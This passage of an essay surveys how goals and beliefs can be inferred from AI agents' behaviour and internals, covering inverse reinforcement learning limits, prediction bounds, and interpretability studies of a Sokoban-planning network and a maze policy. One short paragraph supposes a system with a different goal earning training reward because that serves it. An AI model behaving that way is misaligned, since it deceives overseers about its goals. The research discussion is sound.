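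*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes a test that looks at the system's internal states as well as its behaviour. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot fully observe the state it is in.) The observer tries to assign each internal state a belief, expressed as probabilities. When the system receives an input and changes state, the new belief must follow from the old belief and the input by Bayes' rule. The system's actions must also be the best given its beliefs and some goal.

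For example, suppose a machine has a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one when it hears a squeak from the left and down by one when it hears a squeak from the right. The machine goes left if the counter is positive. An observer might interpret the counter as a belief about where a mouse is, where each squeak triples the odds that the mouse is on that side. A count of 2 then means odds of nine to one that the mouse is on the left. The interpretation is consistent because every squeak changes the odds exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and going left when the counter is positive is the best way to find the mouse. The machine doesn't plan, and its belief could be wrong, for instance if the squeaks come from a rusty hinge.

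This test is stricter than one that requires only good prediction, because the beliefs attributed to a system must correspond to something that changes inside it. Biehl and Virgo's version requires exact updating by Bayes' rule, so it excludes systems that only approximate the rule. To apply even a looser version to a trained network, an engineer would have to know the network's internal states and how they change.

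## Why behaviour alone does not fix the goal

An observer with good reason to think that a policy pursues a goal may still be unable to tell what the goal is, because an agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs and competence as well as its desires. Someone who walks past a restaurant may dislike the food, may not know the restaurant is there, or may have meant to go in and forgotten.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

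Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual process of producing a policy from a reward function. It starts with a policy, or a record of what someone did, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Engineers have used it to teach cars to drive from human demonstrations, because drivers would struggle to write down everything they care about. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to identify the goal, whereas maximum entropy goal-directedness measures how strongly a goal shapes behaviour.

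Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two difficulties in inferring a reward function from behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same policy, and the observer needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's actions depend on its reward. She might assume that the agent always takes the best action, or that it takes better actions more often, but people do neither exactly. For example, most methods assume that people discount delayed rewards at a constant rate, and a large body of research suggests that they don't. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward.

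*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes harmless ambiguity about an agent's reward function from ambiguity caused by too little evidence. An example of the harmless kind is that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A constant reward also fits every policy, because an agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any action. For the second kind, suppose an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. It may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get some reward at square y and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Watching it in a different grid could show which is true.

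### One policy, three explanations

All this assumes that the observer knows how competent the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function and a "planner" that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both parts from it.

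For example, suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B, and always presses A. At least three pairs explain this.

| Explanation | Reward for A | Reward for B | What the planner does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A and is competent | 1 | 0 | Picks the button with the most reward | A |
| Wants B and always errs | 0 | 1 | Picks the button with the least reward | A |
| Wants nothing and follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Ignores the reward and picks A | A |

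Observing more behaviour does not help. If the experimenter adds a button C and the agent still presses A, the second explanation can give C a reward of 0.5, so that A is still the worst choice for an agent that wants B. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and they still find that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward.

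Preferring the simplest explanation does not fix the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Suppose the shortest program for the policy itself takes 1,000 bits, and simple steps such as applying a planner to a reward function add 20 bits. No pair that yields the policy can be much shorter than 980 bits, because running its planner on its reward would then give a program for the policy shorter than 1,000 bits. But "wants nothing and follows this policy" takes only about 1,020 bits, so it is always close to the shortest. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds a few more bits, so "wants B and always errs" is about as simple as "wants A and is competent". Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem.

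Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for human beings the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones, because it has to separate what people want from their biases, and describing those biases takes a lot of information. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong that effect is for chocolate and for wine, and why the two differ. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it is less convincing for a simple artificial agent, where the sensible explanation may be as short as any other. Even then, a preference for simplicity could not choose between explanations of equal length. The whole argument also depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

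If the observer knows the entire policy, the three explanations predict the same button presses. They differ in whether helping the agent would mean giving it A, giving it B, or leaving it alone. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about a helper that knows nothing about the true reward. Whatever the helper does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

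The explanations also matter for prediction when the observer has seen only part of the policy, which is always the case for safety researchers studying a large network. If someone disconnects the button, an agent whose goal is A might find a new way to get it, while one that follows the rule "press A" would keep pressing the button.

### Known desires, unknown beliefs

An observer who knows what an agent wants, and that it is perfectly rational, may still be unable to predict what it will do after its environment changes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world and takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer can measure this utility, which runs from 0 to 1, and has seen the results of every decision in the training environment. The agent's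 model predicts those results correctly, a condition they call grounding. When the environment changes, the agent knows about the change.

The paper's example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call a pill and an injection. A patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, and 40% of the patients in training were at level 1. At level 1, the pill cured all patients and the injection cured half. At level 2, each treatment cured a third. After training, the system has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which puts them all at level 1.

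The observer cannot tell which treatment the agent will choose, even though the pill looks like the obvious choice. Without the second drug, 60% of patients would have been at level 2, and nobody has seen how either treatment works on these patients at level 1. If the agent believes that the injection would cure all of them and the pill none, it expects the injection to cure 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 of all patients and the pill only 0.4. If it believes the opposite, it expects the pill to cure everyone and the injection only 0.2. Both beliefs fit everything that happened in training.

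In a simple case like this, where the agent has no other information about each patient, the bound has the form

smallest possible advantage of d over d* = s(d) − s(d*) − (1 − p)

Here p is the share of training cases in which the new condition already held, and s(d) is the total utility that decision d earned in those cases, divided by the number of all training cases. The smallest possible advantage of the pill over the injection is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and that of the injection over the pill is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8. The observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative's smallest possible advantage over it is above zero. If 90% of the training patients had been at level 1, with the same cure rates, the pill's smallest possible advantage would have been 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, and she could have ruled out the injection.

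Since s(d) cannot be larger than p, the observer in this simple case can rule anything out only if the new condition held in more than half of training. The bound is also exact. If it is not positive, some model fits the training data and makes the agent prefer the other decision.

Seeing the agent in several environments narrows the range. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, every decision remains possible. In another version of the example, the system moves to an older population, and the observer knows that 90% of them are at level 1 but not why. The pill's advantage is then at least −0.55, while the injection's could be as low as −1, a bound that gives no information.

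Bellot and colleagues then weaken their assumptions one by one. If the agent's probabilities for the training environment may be off by up to 0.1, the two bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent notices only differences in utility above some threshold, the bound must exceed that threshold before the observer can rule anything out. The agent may also have learned to pursue something that merely correlates with the measured utility. If at least 90% of patients who count as cured by the official measure also count as cured by the agent's own measure, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. With no known connection between the two measures, both bounds fall to −1.

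Bellot and colleagues show that some of an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Suppose we call an agent fair if it believes that a patient would have done just as well had he belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with this belief, so nobody can conclude from behaviour alone that an agent intends to be unfair.

These results cover agents that respond rationally to news about a change. An engineer can sometimes predict a reactive policy's behaviour much better by ignoring beliefs. Suppose the medical system is a frozen Q-table whose only input is blood pressure, and that at level 1 it has learned a value of 1 for the pill and 0.5 for the injection. Once every patient arrives at level 1, the engineer can be certain that the system will give them all the pill, even though the bounds rule out nothing.

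The bounds can also be wrong about a model-free agent. For example, the Q-learner that kept returning to the spoiled cheese did what no rational agent with its experience would have done. An observer is worse off with a large network than with either the table or the ideal agent, because she doesn't know how much of the network's response to the change comes from lookup and how much from something like a model.

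### Why people and animals are easier

People usually work out one another's goals correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone.

One objection to using the intentional stance on neural networks is that we lack the background knowledge that makes it work for animals and artefacts. We already know roughly what animals want and what artefacts are for. A mouse needs food, and someone built an alarm clock to wake people up. When we watch the mouse, we only have to work out which piece of cheese it is after. With a network of a trillion parameters, we don't know which goals are likely, or even whether our ideas about how goals lead to actions apply to it.

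Almost any behaviour fits some utility function, as the attempts to score goal-directedness showed, so talking about utility functions instead of human desires does not help to identify a system's goal. Saying that a future system will maximise some utility function therefore tells us almost nothing about what it will do. And if the system pursues its goal imperfectly, we cannot tell from its behaviour alone which of its actions are mistakes.

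The objection undermines the intentional stance as a method for predicting networks, unless we have some other way to identify their goals, as we do for mice from our knowledge of animals' needs. It does not refute Dennett's claim about what it is to have beliefs and desires.

### Restricting the candidates

One reply is to restrict both the goals an agent might have and how badly it might pursue them. Even if the observer of the two buttons allows only "wants A" and "wants B", both fit an agent that always presses A, because an agent that wants B might systematically choose the worse option. If she also assumes that the agent takes better actions at least as often as worse ones, and acts at random when it is indifferent, then an agent that always presses A must want A. MacDermott and colleagues allow agents that systematically choose the worse option, so "wants B" would score as highly as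 "wants A".

In familiar situations, training gives an observer reason to assume that a model-free policy is competent. It gives her no such reason in new situations, where she most needs the assumption. If she watched the Q-learner's trips to the spoiled cheese and assumed the agent was competent, she would conclude that it preferred spoiled cheese to water.

### Choosing the tests

Another reply is to put the agent in environments chosen to reveal its reward function. Amin and Singh show that this can work very well when the experimenter can decide where every action leads and the agent behaves optimally in each environment she builds.

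She first finds the state with the highest reward by pairing up the states and building an environment in which the agent can either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which state it likes at least as much as the other, so each environment halves the number of candidates. She finds the state with the lowest reward in the same way. Then, for every other state, she offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent prefers the state to a 50% chance of the best one, but prefers a 75% chance to the state, the state's reward is between 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. She adjusts the odds until the estimate is precise enough.

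Because she can test all the states at once, the number of environments she needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states, she would need about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to estimate the others to within 0.01. The guarantees are weaker if she must choose from a fixed list of environments, but Amin and Singh show that she can still do nearly as well as the list allows by always picking the test that is sure to eliminate the most reward functions.

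But the method depends on the agent acting optimally in every new environment. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing the agent in more environments does not help if the observer is unsure how rational it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* says the method also assumes perfect generalisation to new environments, which it says is doubtful for agents built from language models.

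Suppose an agent has a frozen model-free policy, and the experimenter swaps the rooms in the cheese and water maze so that "right" now leads to the water. The agent's Q-table still chooses "right". If she assumes that the agent is optimal, its choice in the first maze implies that it likes cheese at least as much as water, and its choice in the second implies the reverse, so she must conclude that it doesn't care which it gets. That fairly describes a Q-table that ranks "right" highest, but she would reach the same conclusion about an agent that badly wanted cheese and had not noticed the swap.

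She could instead train the agent again in each new maze. It would then learn to go left for the cheese, and the method would correctly find that cheese has the higher reward. But she would only have recovered the reward function she used to train it.

An observer can still learn about a frozen policy by choosing which environments to test it in, provided that she doesn't assume it behaves optimally in them. If the policy finds the cheese after many kinds of change to the environment, she can rule out simple rules such as "go right". She learns how the policy generalises, which is what she needs to know to predict its behaviour.

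### Using the training reward

The designer of a model-free policy already has the information that inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover. She chose the reward and knows the training algorithm that turned it into the policy. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the training reward and algorithm are a pair that correctly explains the policy.

The reward function and training environment explain how an agent's policy came about, and they make the policy unlikely to pursue anything that would often have reduced its reward in training. But as Turner argued, training selects just as strongly for pursuing whatever always accompanied the reward. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin that the agent was trained to collect was always at the end of the level, so training also selected for reaching the end of the level.

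The training reward does not directly rule out the hypothesis that the agent wants B and always errs either, because reward depends on what the agent does and not on why. Such a network would have to work out how to get B and then reliably do the opposite. Training seems unlikely to produce it, since a network that gets A more directly would earn the same reward. This is a good reason to dismiss the hypothesis, but it comes from what we know about training, not from watching the agent.

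A more serious possibility is that a system with a different goal earns reward in training because doing so is useful to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives this as one reason for not relying on behaviour alone. The system would have to work out how its present behaviour will affect what happens to it later, which a Q-table cannot do but a large network might.

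Even if the policy pursues the training reward, we don't know what it believes. Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows the agent's utility, but in their medical example she still cannot predict which treatment the agent will choose. If the policy is model-free, she must also ask whether it has any beliefs about what its actions cause.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how the agent reaches its decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has an excellent hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let him win, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She would have opposite desires and opposite beliefs in the two cases,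 but make the same decision.

If Alice were a computer program, her code might show which explanation was right. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if that chance was above 50%, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if it was below 50%. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading the code this way works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. A trained network's internal states have no names, so an engineer must first find out what they stand for.

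## What networks trained without a model compute inside

Researchers can find out what a network's internal states represent by finding ones that match something in the agent's surroundings or its later behaviour, then changing them to see what the agent does. They have done this with several small networks trained with model-free methods to solve mazes and puzzles. The best-studied one works out routes before it acts, although its designers gave it neither a model nor a planning procedure.

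### How a network with fixed parameters can look ahead

Even when a policy's weights are frozen, the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, change with every observation. A recurrent network also carries some activations from one step to the next, which gives it a memory it can use to carry out a computation over several steps.

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used a model-free method to train a recurrent network on the two-step task. The network's inputs included its last action and the reward that followed. After the researchers froze its parameters, the network still adjusted its choices from trial to trial, using only its memory. When an unlikely transition ended in a reward, it tended to switch to the other first action, as a planner does.

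Slow model-free learning can therefore produce a network that contains a second, faster way of learning. The result is weaker evidence that the network plans, because Akam and colleagues had already shown that a learner can make nearly the same choices as a planner by estimating which state currently gives more reward and applying a fixed rule to that estimate. The network had trained on many trials in which the more rewarding state changed, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn such a rule.

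### Sokoban and the behaviour of a planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can push one box at a time but cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single careless move can make a level impossible to finish. Researchers use the game to study planning because a player who pursues immediate progress often loses.

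Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used a policy-gradient method with a critic to train a recurrent network on Sokoban levels with four boxes and four targets. The network, called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), contains no simulator of the game and no search procedure. It keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board and updates them using the numbers for neighbouring squares. The version that worked best has three layers and runs through them three times before each action, with each run called a tick.

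Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network because of its inner workings if it has learned from examples to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. Block would say that the inner workings might rule it out. Guez and colleagues instead looked for three abilities that a planner should have: handling a huge variety of new situations, learning from relatively little data, and benefiting from extra computing time.

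The DRC solved 80% of new levels after 20 million steps of training and 99% after a billion. A large ResNet, which has no memory, solved 14% and 96% at the same points. The DRC beat networks with some built-in structure for planning. After a billion steps, one that simulates ahead with a learned model solved 84%, and one whose layout copies a planning algorithm solved 56%. The DRC also generalised well after training on small sets of levels.

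To test the effect of thinking time, the researchers held the agent still for a few steps at the start of a level, so that the network ran on an unchanging board. The agent then solved considerably more levels. In a later replication, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond sixteen steps.

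The DRC is not a lookup table, because a lookup table would not do better when given the same board twice. But the improvement may only reflect the time the network needs to combine information from distant squares. Apart from a summary of the whole board, each update combines information only from neighbouring squares, so this may take several ticks. The network could then apply many shallow rules.

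### Telling a plan from a correlate

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC to decide between these explanations. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. By this definition, an agent can plan without a separate model of the environment, as long as it predicts consequences somehow.

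A network's activations can correlate with its future behaviour without encoding a plan, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. Sokoban involves no chance, and the trained agent always takes the action it rates highest, so the board and the network's memory together determine everything it will do. A clever enough observer could predict the agent's whole route from its activations even if the network never computed anything beyond the next step. In the simpler corridor example, the agent's presence in cell 1 predicts a visit to cell 3, although its table contains no route.

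The observer should therefore read the activations with a method too simple to do any planning itself. She should also edit the activations that appear to encode a plan and check whether the agent's later behaviour changes to match, which should not happen if they merely correlate with that behaviour.

### Reading the routes

The DRC that Bush and colleagues studied had trained on 900,000 levels and solved 97.3% of new ones. They guessed that it would plan square by square, since what happens on a square in Sokoban depends on the neighbouring squares. For each square, they asked in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did, and from which direction the agent itself would next step onto it. They took the correct answers from what the agent did in the rest of the level.

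They then trained linear probes, which score each possible answer with a weighted sum of activations. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations that one layer has for one square. With five possible answers (four directions and "never"), each of these probes had 160 weights.

The researchers graded the probes by F1 score, which is 1 if a probe finds every case of a direction and has no false positives. For box pushes, the probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. Probes of the same kind given only a single square of the board scored 0.31 for "right" and 0 for the other directions, but this comparison is rather unfair because one square gives little information about where boxes will go. With three-by-three patches, probes on the board scored between 0.40 and 0.42, and probes on the activations scored between 0.93 and 0.94.

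Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". They trained much larger probes on all of a layer's activations to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. These did only slightly better than probes trained on the board. So the DRC seems to store the directions in which boxes will leave particular squares, rather than a list of actions.

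The arrows usually connect to form routes from particular boxes to particular targets. Some are wrong, especially early in a level, but the network almost always corrects them later.

### Watching a plan form

If the network works out its routes, they should improve when it has more time to compute. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 levels, which gave the network fifteen extra ticks, and the decoded routes became steadily more accurate. In snapshots from the first 50 million steps of training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its routes well.

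Their most telling test uses a corridor with one entrance. At the far end are a box and a target. Another target lies in the entrance, with another box next to it, and the agent starts beside that box. Pushing the near box onto the near target blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible, though it is the obvious move. The researchers built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps with a corridor of 2 squares, one with 6 squares, two with 10 and three with 14.

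The decoded plans explain why longer corridors take longer, which a stored rule such as "never block a corridor" would not. The plans grow backwards from the corridor's far end, and when the route reaches the entrance, they change from pushing the near box onto the target to pushing it out of the way.

The researchers also changed the board in ways that never occurred in training. When they added a wall across a planned route after the first step, the network replaced the route with a longer one. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network switched to the shortcut in some levels but kept to the longer route in others. The researchers suggest that the network treats some routes as finished and stops looking for better ones.

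This resembles the test with the key and the open door. The DRC often passes it, adjusting its route without any new reward, but these are selected examples and do not show how often it succeeds in general.

### Editing the routes

To test whether the agent uses the routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to succeed. The agent normally takes the short way. A trained probe has a set of 32 weights for each answer, and adding these weights to the activations for a square makes the network represent that answer there. The researchers added the weights for "never" on the squares of the short way and the weights for a single arrow at the start of the long way, then left the network to fill in the rest of the route.

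They made these edits in 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and in 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random numbers of similar overall size instead.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, using the probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
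| Agent's route, using random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, using random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely with the numbers used. Edits using the probe's weights worked much more often on average. After those edits, the decoded plan usually showed the whole longer route, so the agent did more than respond to a push at the first square.

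Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on their own DRC. They tried to change the direction of individual moves in ordinary hard levels, which may have only one good solution. Edits to a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time. Many edits failed where the new direction would have left the box stuck, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, and this rate was 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the more generous count.

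The low figures for the agent's own moves seem to conflict with the success rates above 90% in the table. Part of the explanation may be that the specially built levels always offered a second good way to walk. Both teams also think the box routes are the core of the plan. If the network works out the agent's steps from those routes, editing a step leaves the underlying box route unchanged.

The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, although every step costs it a little reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its decoded plans changed 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. A network they trained with a lower penalty for standing still spent as many steps on cycles overall, but stood still for more of those steps. This suggests that the circling gives the network time to improve its plan. Someone who saw the circling without seeing the plans might take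 it for a fault, and Orseau and colleagues' method classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device.

### Does the network compare plans?

There is good evidence that the DRC forms plans and acts on them. The second of the three conditions, that it evaluates plans by predicting their consequences, is harder to establish. Bush and colleagues think the DRC meets it because the decoded routes change when there is a problem with them. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor where the agent could not have got behind the box to push it further, and the network replaced that route with a longer one.

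Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. A network that searches generates several complete or partial plans, predicts how each will turn out, and selects the best. They looked for an activation that represents how good a plan is and did not find one. The benefit of thinking time also did not match the number of positions that a standard search program had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search in this sense, but say it might search in a way they did not test for.

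*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the network's parameters, gives a clearer picture of how the network finds routes. It reports that the DRC stores its future box moves in certain channels, called "path channels". A channel holds one number for each square, and each path channel corresponds to one direction. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will be pushed right. Small sets of weights, called kernels, pass activity between neighbouring squares, and the kernels linking path channels match the way each action changes a position.

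As a simplified example, suppose a box stands on square 1 of an empty row and the target is square 7. The "right" channel starts with a high value on square 1. One kernel copies high values one square to the right each round, marking squares 2, 3 and 4 in three rounds. Another works back from the target and marks squares 6, 5 and 4. The two trails meet at square 4, which gives the network a complete route. If the row contained a wall, the network would put negative values there, which would stop a trail from passing through.

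The kernels encode where actions lead, which the Q-table did not. Because the network applies the same kernels to every square, it can use this information on boards it has never seen. Taufeeque and colleagues call this information part of a learned transition model, a model of how actions change the state. They describe the whole process as similar to planning from both ends at once.

I think this evidence is enough to say that the DRC pushes a box right partly because doing so leads towards a target. The argument against goals in model-free agents assumed that an action's value can change only when the agent takes that action, which is false here. The evidence is also the kind that Block's view requires, because it concerns how the behaviour is produced. It does not show that the network could plan for any other end, since every study tested it on pushing boxes onto targets and its internal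 mechanisms closely suit that task.

### How far the result extends

The DRC's activations form a grid that matches the board, so a trail of activity can follow a box's route. This layout makes this kind of planning easy to learn, so Bush and colleagues also tested other cases. One was a DRC that ran only one tick per step, which makes it a fairly ordinary recurrent network. It also represented routes and responded to edits.

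A ResNet, which has no memory and no repeated ticks, did the same. Probes for box routes improved from layer to layer until about the tenth, and probes for the agent's own route improved until about the sixteenth. The ResNet seems to do in successive layers what the DRC does in successive ticks. Its action depends only on the current observation, but if it revises routes before choosing that action, it is not a reactive policy. An engineer therefore cannot infer from a policy's lack of memory that it is reactive.

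The same probes found little in another game, a small version of Pac-Man in which ghosts chase the agent. The researchers had more success when they probed only for which squares the agent would visit in the next sixteen steps, but they did not test whether editing these predictions changed the agent's behaviour. They say it remains an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in a general environment. Their paper also cites Jenner and colleagues, who found evidence of looking ahead inside a network that plays chess.

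### A goal that researchers could move

A network can also represent where it is going without any sign that it plans how to get there. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network had been trained with a model-free method to guide a mouse to cheese, with an image of the whole maze as its input. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the region where the cheese had been during training.

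The researchers found eleven channels, partway through the network, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. When they raised the activity at another place in one of these channels, the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze, although there was no cheese there. They could also make the mouse largely ignore the cheese by subtracting, as the network ran, the difference between its activations for the same maze with and without cheese.

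In these mazes, the network has something close to a goal in the third sense, an internal representation that guides action. This representation is separate enough from the rest of the network that researchers can change the destination without impairing the network's ability to get there. An engineer who wanted to redirect an agent that uses a Q-table would instead have to change the values along the whole route.

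The control was only partial. Several channels carry the same information, and the network was harder to steer to some destinations than others. It is also unclear what the channels represent. They might track cheese or just a yellow patch in the image, which are the same thing in ordinary mazes. The experiment does not show that the network compares routes either, since it might only combine the direction of the cheese with the layout of nearby walls.

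### When an agent must have a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General Agents Contain World Models* that any agent, however it was trained, must have learned a predictive model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

The theorem applies to agents that receive a goal as an input, along with the current state. A goal might be to reach one place, then another, and then take a certain action. The environment must have fixed rules and a finite number of states. The agent must be able to observe the state, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the shortfall allowed.

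The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. In a simplified example, suppose a step on ice goes as intended 70% of the time, but the experimenter does not know this. She gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can bet that at most k of 100 steps will go as intended, or that more than k will. Its first action shows which bet it has chosen, and it then takes the 100 steps.

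If k is 69, "more than k" has the better chance, about 55%. If k is 70, "at most k" has the better chance, about 54%. A perfect agent therefore changes its bet when k reaches 70, and the experimenter can infer that the probability is about 0.70. Now suppose δ is 0.2, so the agent's chance of success may be up to 20% below the best possible. It may then choose wrongly when k is 69 or 70, where the two bets are almost equally good, but not at any other k. The experimenter can still place the probability between 0.69 and 0.71. Goals with more steps on the ice would give a finer estimate.

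The theorem doesn't cover many model-free agents. The Q-learner in the cheese and water maze has one fixed set of rewards and can't take instructions, so nobody can test it this way. Richens and colleagues also show that the result doesn't hold for agents that can achieve only immediate goals, because their choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover the Sokoban network either, because that network always has the same kind of goal. The discovery that it still learned part of a model is therefore separate from the theorem.

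The word "contain" in the title could also mislead. The theorem shows that an experimenter can work out the model from the agent's policy, not that the agent uses the model to choose its actions. A table listing the best action for every state and every goal would meet all the conditions, and the experimenter could recover the ice's behaviour from it, but it would plan no more than Block's machine does. No agent of realistic size could hold such a table, so the theorem gives a good reason to look for a usable model inside. It also lends some support to Bellot and colleagues' assumption that a capable agent acts as if it had a model of the world.

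### Training a classifier to recognise goals

Probing for routes or cheese works only if the researcher can guess what to look for. Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to avoid this guesswork in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* by training classifiers to recognise goal-directedness in general.

The method compares three kinds of policy. A "random" policy assigns an arbitrary action to each state. A "dense" policy does well on a reward function that gives random rewards everywhere. A "sparse" policy does well on a reward function that gives rewards in only a few places, so the agent usually has to look further ahead. A policy counts as more goal-directed if it is more likely to have come from the sparse group than from the dense group, or from either of these than from the random group.

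Suppose a classifier has learned from equal numbers of dense and random policies, and gives a new policy π a probability p of being dense. The score is then

G(π) = P(π | dense) / P(π | random) = p / (1 − p)

so a policy with p = 0.8 is four times as likely to arise in the dense group as in the random one.

In 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions, policies that were good for some reward function stayed in the same state less often than random policies. This was the most useful clue for classifying policies, and simple classifiers could use it to separate the random ones from the others. However, they could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense rewards.

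Xu and Rivera then trained 100 Q-tables in a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, half with sparse rewards and half with dense ones. New classifiers learned to tell these apart, but their results on other policies were odd. They classified policies trained on the game's normal reward as dense-reward policies, although that reward is fairly sparse. They also rated policies produced by Monte Carlo tree search about as goal-directed as the Q-tables. Xu and Rivera call these tests inconclusive. They suggest that the taxi's main reward threw off the classifiers because the agent can collect it only once, whereas an agent with random rewards can return to a good state repeatedly.

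They also applied the idea to a language model's activations, and their classifier could tell whether fine-tuning had scored every word or only a few.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that such methods start from examples that someone has already labeled goal-directed. Without exact criteria for having a goal, nobody can check whether a classifier has learned to detect goals or something else that happened to accompany them in the examples. In this case the designers assumed that sparse rewards produce goal-directedness, so a more accurate classifier would only be better at detecting the effects of sparse rewards.

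They also argue that an agent may have no internal representation of a goal. They cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues in which brain activity in mice tracked the animal's progress through a task, so the brain did not need to represent the goal itself. This is not true of every system, since researchers found the maze network's internal representation of its destination's position and changed it.

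The objection is weaker against the work on Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also began with their own idea of what a plan would look like, but they could test it against the agent's later behaviour. When they looked for a list of future actions, this test showed that they were wrong. Xu and Rivera had no comparable check, so when their classifiers rated tree search no higher than a Q-table, they could not tell whether the classifiers or their own expectations were wrong.

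## Predicting a policy in situations it was not trained on

Researchers have examined very few policies as closely as the Sokoban network. For most others, an engineer predicting what a policy will do in a new situation has only its past behaviour and her knowledge of its training. Attributing a goal to the policy seems to help, because an agent can keep the same goal when its circumstances change. But behaviour in training usually fits several goals, and those goals may require different actions after a distribution shift.

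### Agents that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on modified versions of Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. Each agent was a network without memory whose only input was the pixels on the screen. The researchers trained it on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, using a policy-gradient method with a critic, and then tested it without further training on levels that differed systematically from the training levels.

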